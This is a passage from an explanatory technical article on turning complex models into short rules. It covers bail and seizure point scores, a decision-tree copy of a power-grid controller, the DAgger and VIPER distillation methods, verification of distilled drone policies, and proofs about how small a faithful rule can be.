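Rules with at most five features and weights from -3 to 3 reached a mean AUC of 87%. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reached 92% using all the features, an average of 20. Logistic regression with all the features did about as well as the short rules. Rounding the weights explains little of the gap between the short rules and the forests, because it lowered AUC by less than one percentage point compared with unrounded weights on the same features. The forests do better mainly because they can represent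 patterns that no sum of points can.

A five-feature score can be longer than it sounds, because Jung and colleagues counted each feature once even if it had several possible answers. Their example score for credit risk has five features but 13 lines with points, some negative, and most loan officers would want that on paper. Jung and colleagues also measured only compression loss and did not have anyone add up a score for a real or imaginary case.

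Rounding at the end is a shortcut, and better whole-number weights might exist. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, search for them directly with a method called SLIM. In the simplified form that *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives, SLIM solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i\,\beta^{T}x_i\le 0\right]+\lambda_0\lVert\beta\rVert_0+\lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1,$$

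where the weights $\beta$ must be whole numbers within a set range, $x_i$ holds the items of case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 or -1 depending on the outcome. The first term is the share of cases the score gets wrong. The second charges a fixed price $\lambda_0$ for every item used, and the third favors small weights.

Such searches can take a long time. Jung and colleagues allowed SLIM up to six hours per model, and it found a provably best score for only seven of the 21 datasets. Both methods averaged 86% accuracy, and their accuracy was nearly identical even on those seven. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) argues that approximations reduce accuracy, but this comparison shows little sign of it. SLIM's clearer advantage is that users can impose extra conditions, such as "use one of these two items but not both".

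### Two facts about a defendant

At a first hearing in the United States, a judge can either release the defendant on a promise to return or set bail, and many people who can't pay wait in jail. Jung and colleagues analyzed 165,000 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office brought between 2010 and 2015. In that jurisdiction, the only legally relevant question was whether the defendant would come back to court. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date.

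Given all 64 features, the recipe picked five: age, missed court dates, type of charge, unstable housing and type of defense lawyer. Unstable housing carried 3 points, the same as two missed court dates. Scoring housing this way may be statistically sound, but it would jail poorer people more often. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers themselves narrowed the list to age and missed court dates.

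Using the two-feature score, judges would release 79% of defendants, and the researchers estimate that 13.0% would miss a court date. The share of defendants facing bail would fall from 31% to 21%. The researchers describe this as detaining a third fewer people, although 45% of those with bail set eventually got out anyway. At any release rate they chose, the score did almost as well as a random forest with all 64 features.

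The headline result depends on the threshold. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, used weights up to 10 and a more lenient cut-off. Its rule would release 84% of defendants and halve the number facing bail, with an estimated 13.6% missing court. As with the chest-pain trees, someone has to decide how many more missed court dates to accept in order to release more defendants.

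Judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others 50%, although they saw similar people. Judges released defendants with no missed court dates most often, but among the rest, release had little to do with risk. They released young defendants with two or more missed dates about as often as older ones with one.

Judges may already follow short rules, though different and not very good ones, rather than weighing too many things. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a study of British bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton (2001), in which fast-and-frugal trees with a few cues described the decisions accurately. Jung and colleagues expect simple rules to make bail more equitable and more efficient, though there are proofs that simplifying a rule can reduce both equity and efficiency.

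### What would the detained defendants have done?

Court records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not what someone would have done if the judge had released them instead of setting bail. Any estimate of how a new rule would perform therefore involves guesswork.

Jung and colleagues used the real outcome wherever the rule and the judge chose the same action, and a statistical prediction everywhere else. With $\rho(x_i)$ for the rule's action in case $i$, $a_i$ for the judge's action and $r_i=1$ if the defendant missed court, the estimated rate of missed court dates is

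$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[\rho(x_i)=a_i\right]+\hat r_i(\rho(x_i))\,\mathbf{1}\left[\rho(x_i)\ne a_i\right]\Big),$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted chance of missing court under the rule's action. Suppose the rule and the judge agree on three of five defendants, one of whom missed court. For the other two, the model predicts chances of 70% and 30%. The estimate is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3)/5, or 40%. To keep the test honest, the researchers built the rule on one third of the cases, fitted the prediction model on another and calculated the estimate on the last.

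The method assumes that when two defendants look alike on paper, the one required to post bail was no more likely to flee than the one released without bail. This assumption fails if the judge notices something in the courtroom that never reaches the file. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* makes the related policy point that discretion is most valuable where judges have relevant information that the training data lack.

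Jung and colleagues checked the assumption in two ways. They repeated the estimate for each judge and got 12% to 14% every time, even for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, which left little to guess. They also imagined a hidden trait, such as seeming sympathetic, that doubles the odds of release and doubles or halves the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by half a percentage point. When they tripled the odds instead, the estimates moved by about one point.

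Both shifts are larger than the 0.3 points by which the score supposedly reduces missed court dates. The study therefore supports the claim that the score would cut bail orders by a third with about the same rate of missed dates, but it is weak evidence that more people would turn up. It also doesn't show how judges would use the score. Jung and colleagues cite research in which judges applied risk assessments inconsistently, and overriding a score can reduce its accuracy.

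The bail score and the random forest both learned from whether released defendants came back to court, so the score was not distilled from an AI. Jung and colleagues don't report how often the two agree. Two rules that each set bail for 21% of defendants could disagree about up to 42% of all defendants. An analyst could apply the same three steps to an AI's decisions instead of court outcomes, but even a short description that usually agrees with a bail model can mislead people about what the model uses.

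### Why rough weights lose so little

Jung and colleagues explain their results by treating simplification as noise. Suppose a full model gives every case a score. Among positive cases the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and among negative cases one with mean $\mu_n$ and the same variance. The difference between a random positive and a random negative score then has mean $\mu_p-\mu_n$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

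$$\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_p-\mu_n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now suppose that dropping features and rounding weights adds a random error to each score, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The average difference stays the same, but its variance grows to $2\sigma^2+2\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Writing $\gamma=\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$,

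$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}}=\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right).$$

If the full model has an AUC of 90% and the error has half the variance of the scores ($\gamma = 0.5$), the simple rule still has an AUC of 85%. In the 21 datasets, $\gamma$ averaged only 0.22, which would lower the AUC from 90% to 88%.

The small error makes sense because rounding moves each weight by at most half a point, and some weights go up while others go down. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the errors of five items typically add up to about 0.65 of a point. An error of that size changes the decision only for cases close to the threshold.

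However, the "full model" in this analysis is itself a regression that adds up weighted items. The argument explains why a short sum can replace a long one, but not why a sum could replace a random forest or a neural network.

Sums fail when the meaning of one item depends on another. Suppose patients are in danger if they take exactly one of two drugs, but safe if they take both or neither. A point score must put each drug alone above the alarm threshold $t$, so $w_1>t$ and $w_2>t$. Patients on neither drug score 0 and must not trigger an alarm, so $t$ is at least 0. A patient on both drugs then scores more than $2t$, which is at least $t$, so every choice of weights that satisfies these conditions gives that patient a false alarm.

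One of the 21 datasets had a similar problem. The task was to tell whether White can win a chess endgame with king and rook against a lone king, which depends on where the pieces stand relative to each other. All the additive models did badly. An analyst can add an item for a combination, such as "takes exactly one of the two drugs", but has to know which combination matters, and each added item makes the score harder to use.

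These scores also handle rare but decisive findings poorly, because the error is zero for almost everyone and very large for a few. Suppose one in 100 positive cases has a decisive finding and no other warning sign. Leaving that finding out lowers the AUC by at most one percentage point, so a selection based on average fit may well drop it, and the score would miss all of those cases.

Keeping the decisive finding can also remove the others from the score, because the rounding formula scales every coefficient to the largest one. If the decisive finding has a coefficient of 12 and the others have 1.5, then with $M=3$ the others come to 0.375 and round to zero.

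### A seizure score for intensive care

Some patients with brain injuries or other critical illnesses have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors look for them with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, often for days. Equipment and trained staff are scarce, so hospitals need to know whom to monitor and for how long.

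In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) created 2HELPS2B, a point score for seizure risk. The name is a memory aid for the score's items.

| Letters | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating EEG pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges, such as single spikes | 1 |
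| L | Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent discharges on both | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk of about 5%. The risk rises to 12% at 1 point, 27% at 2, 50% at 3, 73% at 4, 88% at 5, and over 95% at 6 or more. These figures follow from the formula $1/(1+e^{3-s})$ for a total of $s$ points, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

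The data came from 5,427 EEG recordings at three hospitals, about one in eight of which showed a seizure. Brief rhythmic discharges appeared in only 3.2% of recordings, but 69% of those recordings had seizures. 2HELPS2B includes these discharges and gives them double weight, although a short score can easily leave out such a rare but informative finding.

The weights come from RiskSLIM, a relative of SLIM that Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. It also searches among whole numbers, but it minimizes

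$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\lambda^{T}x_i}\right)+C_0\lVert\lambda\rVert_0,$$

where $\lambda$ holds the weights and $C_0$ is the price of each item. SLIM counts wrong decisions at one threshold. The first term here instead penalizes probabilities that are far from what happened, and most of all those that are confident and wrong. Doctors needed accurate probabilities because they choose between treatments according to the risk.

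Rescaling and rounding can make the probabilities from a score much less accurate. Ustun and Rudin tested a similar shortcut on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The shortcut's AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for RiskSLIM, but its probabilities were off by 19.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6, because rescaling had changed how much risk a point stood for. Jung and colleagues largely avoid this problem by looking up how often past defendants with the same total score failed to appear in court, instead of calculating the probability from the points.

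2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.837 for a regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights. Doctors later asked for an even simpler score, with at most four inputs and few cut-offs to check, and the AUC fell to 0.801. RiskSLIM could prove that no score meeting these conditions fit the data better, so the doctors knew that the drop came from their conditions and not from a poor search.

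Like the bail score, 2HELPS2B was fitted to outcomes, here recorded seizures, rather than to an AI's decisions. "There was no model to do this before," Rudin says in Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025).

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six hospitals. The AUC was 0.804, and predicted risks differed from observed risks by about 4 percentage points. The paper also turned the score into a rule for how long to monitor patients who have no seizure in the first hour of EEG.

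| Score after one hour | Share of patients | Monitor for | Chance of missing a later seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 hour (no further monitoring) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 21% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

These chances cover only the first 72 hours, because too few patients stayed on EEG for longer.

Hospitals already use the score. According to Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a year of use at two hospitals cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6%, let them monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million. Duke is Rudin's employer, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* reports a smaller effect at a Texas hospital. Monitoring of low-risk patients fell by 22.5% after the hospital built the score into its electronic records in January 2025, and none of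 those patients had a seizure. This smaller effect may be closer to what other hospitals can expect.

Adding up a 2HELPS2B score is easy, but five of its six items require someone who can read an EEG. The people who entered data for the original study first had to pass an exam on the patterns. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* shows how much depends on that skill. The score had an AUC of 0.81 in these patients, compared with 0.65 for clinical facts that need no EEG, such as age and a recent seizure.

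## A power-grid controller reduced to a decision tree

Some short rules copy an AI, unlike the bail and seizure scores. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that runs a simulated power grid, then let the tree run the grid by itself.

Every line in a power grid can carry only so much power. A line that stays overloaded may disconnect, and its power then shifts to other lines, which can overload in turn. Operators can respond by cutting generation or disconnecting customers, but sometimes rewiring the grid, which engineers call topology control, is enough. In each substation, lines, generators and consumers attach to metal bars called busbars, and moving a line, generator or consumer to a different busbar sends power along other routes.

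The simulated grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (groups of consumers). It belongs to a family of benchmarks for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that the French grid operator RTE launched the series with partners. Every five simulated minutes, the controller reads the load on each line, the generation, the demand and the current wiring, then picks one of 219 actions. A run lasts up to three weeks and ends early if the grid fails.

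### From the network to the tree

The neural controller learned by trial and error, earning rewards for keeping the grid running and its lines below their limits. It gives each action a probability. Dmitruka and Freivalds let it run the grid and recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each of these states, they sampled three actions according to the controller's probabilities, so the same state could appear in the records with different actions. They then fitted a decision tree to these records, with at most 100 leaves, the endpoints where the tree gives an action.

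The resulting tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18, so a decision takes at most 18 questions. The tree picked the controller's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9%.

Of the 219 possible actions, the controller used two far more than any others in the stressed states, about 2,700 and 1,540 times. One rewires substation 8 and the other substation 3. This made the tree's task easier, because it mostly had to learn when to use each of the two.

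Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest with 190,628 nodes (questions and leaves together). It matched the controller's first choice in only 63.3% of states, probably because the larger model was fitting the contradictory records.

### How the tree ran the grid

Each controller faced the same 100 runs, none of which Dmitruka and Freivalds had used for training.

| | Runs that lasted all three weeks | Average length of a run | Average reward |
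|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 3 | 5.5 days | 1,821 |
| Neural controller | 37 | 13.5 days | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 16.4 days | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 59 | 16.4 days | 5,581 |

The tree did better than the controller it copies, so the compression loss is negative. However, the controller was not fully trained. At the end of training it still spread its choices over several actions, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. If the controller also sampled its actions at random during the test, making it always take its most probable action might have closed part of the gap. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report such a run.

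The tree kept the grid running for a total of 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804, although their fidelity differs by 15 percentage points. Perhaps a few switches determine how long most runs last. In that case a rule that always picks the substation 8 action might do nearly as well as the tree, but the study compares the tree only with doing nothing, the controller and the forest.

The averages also don't show some risky moments. In one run that it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but an operator of a real grid might not. In another run, all four controllers failed at about the same time.

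### What the tree asks

The first check in the tree is which busbar element 8 is on. The other checks near the top also mostly concern wiring, and demand comes in only further down. A single leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and leads to the substation 8 action. Most of the smaller leaves around it lead to the substation 3 action. An operator would therefore need only about three checks in most stressed states, and up to 18 in the rest.

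Each step lasts five minutes. Even at ten seconds a question, the longest path through the tree would take three minutes, so an operator with the tree on paper and the grid's state on a screen could in principle keep up. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not test this with operators, so we don't know how often people would lose their place in the tree or misread the wiring.

A more serious problem with using the tree to explain the controller is that the two rely mainly on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each model depends on each input by scrambling the inputs. The neural controller depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, most of all line 11, while the tree depended mainly on the wiring, most of all the busbar of element 8. Such measurements are less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are in a power grid, but the difference was large.

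Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that operators think about switching in terms of wiring, so the tree may be easier to audit than the network. They also warn that the tree may do badly when familiar wiring coincides with unfamiliar electrical conditions. This also affects anyone who uses the tree to predict the controller, because if a line overloads in an unusual way while the wiring stays the same, the controller may react in a way the tree doesn't predict.

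The tree would also make a poor alarm. Its choice differs from the controller's first choice in 21.7% of stressed states, so an operator who treated every disagreement as a warning would get one about every 23 minutes while the grid was under stress. In most of these cases, the tree would have chosen the action that the controller ranked second or third.

### Why a copy drifts off course

The records used to train the grid tree contain only states that the neural controller reached. Training on such records is the simplest way to distill a policy, but it often fails because the copied policy can make a mistake and reach a state that the records don't cover.

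*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this happening in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because it had no example of what to do there. Recording more of the expert's games didn't help, since the expert never got stuck.

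One mistake can therefore lead to many more. Suppose a copy makes a mistake in 1% of the states the AI visits, and a task has 100 steps. If the copy recovers from each mistake at once, we expect one bad step. If it never recovers from its first mistake, we expect about 37 bad steps.

In general, suppose the copy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the states the AI reaches, and each of the $T$ steps can add at most 1 to the loss. The copy's first mistake can happen at any step, with a probability of at most about $\epsilon$ per step, and it can cause losses on up to $T$ steps. The total loss can therefore reach about $T^2\epsilon$.

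Ross and colleagues proposed a repair called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the AI's decisions while the AI runs the task, and fit a copy to them.
2. Let the copy run the task, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the AI what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier records and fit a new copy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the copy that does best in tests.

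The copy's mistakes now produce the examples it needs to learn how to recover from them. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the AI takes over straight afterwards. The loss then grows roughly with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the copy itself reaches. This is a big improvement if the AI can usually recover from a wrong action, but no improvement if a single mistake ruins everything that follows.

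Ross and colleagues trained a program to imitate a human expert at a kart-racing game. When it learned only from recorded laps, it kept falling off the track, however many laps they recorded. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it no longer fell off. DAgger suits distilling an AI even better, because researchers can query a program about thousands of strange situations, which would tire a human expert.

### What one wrong action costs

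DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some are harmless and others cause a blackout. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which weights each state by how much harm a wrong action there would do. Many AI systems already estimate this harm during training.

Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the expected total reward from step $t$ onwards if the AI is in control and the current state is $s$. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected total if someone takes action $a$ now and the AI takes over afterwards. The star refers to the AI's policy, which need not be perfect. The difference $V^*_t(s)-Q^*_t(s,a)$ is the expected reward lost by taking action $a$ once instead of leaving the decision to the AI.

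If we add up these costs along the path that a rule $\rho$ takes, we get exactly the performance lost by replacing the AI's policy $\pi$ with the rule:

$$J(\pi)-J(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V^*_t(s_t)-Q^*_t(s_t,\rho(s_t))\Big)\right].$$

To see why, write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. By definition, $Q^*_t(s_t,\rho(s_t))$ is the expected value of $r_t+V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, the immediate reward plus what the AI would collect from the next state. On average, each term of the sum therefore equals $V^*_t(s_t)-V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-r_t$. When we add the terms, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out:

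$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(V^*_t(s_t)-V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-r_t\Big)=V^*_0(s_0)-V^*_T(s_T)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t.$$

$V^*_T(s_T)$ is zero because the task is over. $V^*_0(s_0)$ equals $J(\pi)$, the AI's expected total reward from the start, and the expected sum of the rewards equals $J(\rho)$, the same total for the rule.

For example, suppose a small grid runs for three hours, each either calm or strained, and the first hour is calm. In each hour, the controller can rewire the grid or wait. The next hour is calm if the controller rewires and strained if it waits. A calm hour earns 10 points either way, while a strained hour earns 4 points if the controller rewires and none if it waits.

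The AI always rewires and earns 30 points. A rule that always waits earns 10 points in the first hour and nothing after that.

| Hour | State under the rule | $V^*$: the AI stays in control | $Q^*$: wait once, then the AI | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 30 | 10 + 14 = 24 | 6 |
| 2 | Strained | 14 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 |
| 3 | Strained | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The AI earns 14 points from a strained grid in hour 2: 4 for rewiring at once and 10 for the calm hour that follows. The three losses add up to 20 points, the difference between 30 and 10.

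The AI never lets the grid become strained, so its records would contain no strained hours, even though those hours account for 14 of the 20 lost points. DAgger would add strained hours to the records. A rule that still waits when the grid is calm but rewires when it is strained earns 24 points and loses only 6.

Garrido-Merchán's identity gives the same total by following the AI's path and using the rule's values. The version here is more convenient for fitting a rule because the AI's values stay fixed while the rule changes between rounds.

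VIPER uses the costs in a simplified form. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. VIPER then runs DAgger, but before it fits each tree it redraws the records so that states with a high weight appear more often. In the example, the strained second hour has a weight of 10 and the calm first hour a weight of 6. A tree with few questions will then tend to spend them on states where a mistake is expensive.

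### What VIPER extracted and verified

Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to distill a neural network that played the video game Pong perfectly into a decision tree. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed 769 nodes to win every point, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

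"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" mainly aimed to make policies that a computer can check. It used a simpler Pong in which the player faces a wall, and its algorithm, VIPER, produced a tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves) that played perfectly in test games. The paper then expressed the tree and the game's physics as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose.

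The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case. The solver then proved that the tree never loses as long as the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves fast enough vertically. Each check took less than five seconds.

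The original neural network did not make this mistake, so the distillation introduced it. A flaw in a distilled tree may not exist in the original network, and a proof that the tree is safe doesn't prove that the network is safe.

VIPER's smallest tree had one question and balanced a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps, the longest possible run. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that this task was easier than the version researchers use now, which lasts 500 steps and has more randomness. On the current version, VIPER trees with up to five questions per decision averaged 457 steps, and those with up to eight averaged 480. A much larger tree, with 9,757 nodes, controlled a simulated running robot.

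### What small trees lose

When a tree has to stay small, VIPER often loses much of the AI's performance. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER's trees scored 0.55 on the task with a key and a door, where the neural network scored 0.97, and 164 on LunarLander, where the network scored 283. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* found that VIPER's weights did not improve on plain DAgger for trees small enough to read. More detailed rules don't always help either. When Garrido-Merchán made the distilled rules finer, fidelity rose above 95% on two simple tasks but leveled off near 78% on LunarLander.

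The weights themselves are part of the problem. They depend only on the worst action, so a mild mistake and a disastrous one in the same state count equally. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, charge each action its own cost instead. They found that this alone requires a larger tree than plain copying does to fit the same data, because the tree has to separate states by what is at stake as well as by the right action. They therefore added a fixed charge $\alpha$ for every disagreement and minimized

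$$\sum_{s}\Big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\rho(s))+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\left[\rho(s)\neq\pi(s)\right]\Big).$$

With a small $\alpha$ the tree aims for performance, and with a large one it aims for fidelity.

An overseer who wants to predict the AI should care about fidelity, which can fall when training gives more weight to decisions where mistakes matter more. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) compared methods in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. With three soldiers on each side, VIPER's trees matched the AI in 66.0% of decisions and DAgger's in 71.7%, and both won about 78% of battles. A method that explicitly rewards agreement with the AI matched it in 89.3% of decisions and won 88% of battles. With eight soldiers on each side, VIPER and DAgger both matched the AI in about 77% of decisions, but DAgger's trees won 23% of battles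 and VIPER's won less than 1%.

Another response is to stop training the tree to imitate the policy. *SPOT* (2025) argues that the best policy may be too complex for a small tree to imitate well, while a different and simpler strategy might suit the tree well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

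Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained trees on the task itself in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but trees can't easily learn this way because their questions have only yes-or-no answers. The researchers round each answer to yes or no when the tree acts, but ignore the rounding when they calculate the adjustments.

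Their trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with 60 for distilled trees of depth 5 and 292 for those of depth 8. On the 500-step pole-balancing task, they scored a perfect 500, while the distilled trees scored 446 and 476. On LunarLander, they scored -57, better than the distilled trees' -197 and -150 but far below the neural network's 241. A small tree may be unable to land the craft well.

One of these trees showed that its agent had learned the wrong goal. The agent had to walk around lava to reach a goal square that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree contained no question about where the goal was. The agent followed the wall and avoided lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested. After they retrained the agent with random positions, its new tree checked for the goal.

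This is a good example of oversight by reading a policy, and it worked because the tree was itself the policy. If the tree had been a copy of another policy, the missing question might have been a copying error. But training a tree directly can't help someone who has to oversee a neural network that is already in use.

### Cutting branches

Researchers can also start with a large tree and prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled neural networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. They then counted how often the policy passed through each node, removed the least visited nodes and ran the policy again. If the reward fell too far, they put the nodes back and tried removing half as many.

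On a version of LunarLander with adjustable thrust, the full tree's reward was 237 points. The reward fell to 138 at 116 leaves but rose again to 206 at 32 leaves. Rewards varied so much between landings that these differences are hard to interpret. On the pole-balancing task, one pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because some rarely visited nodes turn out to be crucial. But if a branch handles an emergency that never occurs in the test runs, removing it won't lower the reward in the test and may do serious harm later. The test runs should therefore include many emergencies if people will use the rule in them.

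Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves to estimate how easy a tree is to understand. They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better, and they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure questions.

### Trees for a computer and trees for a person

The table compares four machine-learned trees with the Canadian C-spine rule, giving the total size and longest path of each.

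| Tree | Questions in the whole tree | Most questions in one decision |
|---|---|---|
| C-spine rule | 3 | 3 |
| Directly trained trees (average size) | about 25 | 7 |
| Power-grid tree | 99 | 18 |
| VIPER's perfect Pong tree | 384 | 16 at most |
| Drone tree | about 1,800 | 15 |

Many doctors misremember even three criteria, as happened with the Ottawa ankle rules. Of the trees in the table, only the C-spine rule has been tested with people carrying it out.

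The drone trees come from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026). In the simulation, a team of drones moves around a 20-by-20 grid, exchanges messages and tries to capture three targets without colliding. Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's neural policy into a tree with about 1,800 leaves. In teams of five, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of cases. With a maximum depth of 10 instead of 15, agreement fell to 91.2%.

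A computer can handle trees of this size. Farooq and Iqbal translated them into the input format of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, and checked 18 requirements. The check took 52 minutes for five drones. The trees met 16 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The trees failed one requirement about capturing all the targets in time and one about dividing up the work.

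These results apply to the trees, but the drones fly with the neural networks. If a tree and a network disagree in a share $\epsilon$ of states over $H$ steps, the network's collision probability can exceed the tree's by up to $H\epsilon$. Here that bound is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks as well and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. This was close to the trees' result partly because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when drones were near a collision.

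The drone trees would be useless to a person in a hurry, though a computer could still use them. Flying the drones by these trees would mean answering up to 15 questions per drone at every step, for five drones at once. Many of the questions need calculations, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of drones within radio range. The grid tree's longest path is longer, but a grid operator has five minutes and only one decision to make.

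Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes, which trace the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. These extracts are short enough to read and perhaps to follow. But the 97.9% fidelity and the PRISM results are for the full trees, and Farooq and Iqbal report neither for the extracts. Similarly, the published diagram of the power-grid tree shows only the top three levels, while the 78.3% agreement and the 59 completed runs are for the full 18-level tree. Before operators rely on the three-level version, someone would have to measure its fidelity and test how well it runs the grid.

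## Proofs about how simple a faithful rule can be

The power-grid tree had 99 questions and the drone trees about 1,800. The policies may require trees that large, the fitting method may have added unnecessary questions, or a tree may have been the wrong kind of rule. Proofs help distinguish these explanations because they apply to every rule of a given kind.

### Three of five signs

Suppose a hospital's AI calls a doctor whenever a patient has at least three of five warning signs. A one-line checklist reproduces this policy exactly: "Call a doctor if at least three of the five signs are present." A decision tree that checks one sign at a time needs 20 leaves to do the same.

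To count them, let $L(a,b)$ be the number of leaves a tree still needs when $a$ more present signs would settle on "doctor" and $b$ more absent signs would settle on "wait". If either number is zero, the decision is made and one leaf is enough. Otherwise the tree asks about another sign. A yes lowers $a$ by one and a no lowers $b$ by one, so

$$L(a,b)=L(a-1,b)+L(a,b-1).$$

This gives $L(1,1)=2$, $L(2,2)=6$, $L(3,2)=10$ and $L(3,3)=20$. The signs are interchangeable, so asking about them in a different order doesn't make the tree smaller. With 21 signs and a threshold of 11, the checklist still takes one line, but the tree needs 705,432 leaves.

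The tree is large because it can't merge branches. A nurse who has found one sign present and one absent is in the same position whichever came first, yet the tree has a separate branch for each order. A flowchart whose branches can rejoin needs only nine questions in total. No patient requires more than five questions, so the tree isn't slow to use, but it is hard to take in as a whole.

The checklist is also equivalent to a vote among five decision trees that each test one sign. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that fewer, larger trees can produce the same result. For a majority vote over $n$ signs, $n-2$ trees are enough if each can have on the order of $n^2$ nodes.

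Other policies are better suited to a decision tree. For example, no point score can pick out the patients who take exactly one of two drugs, but a tree can do it with only two questions per patient.

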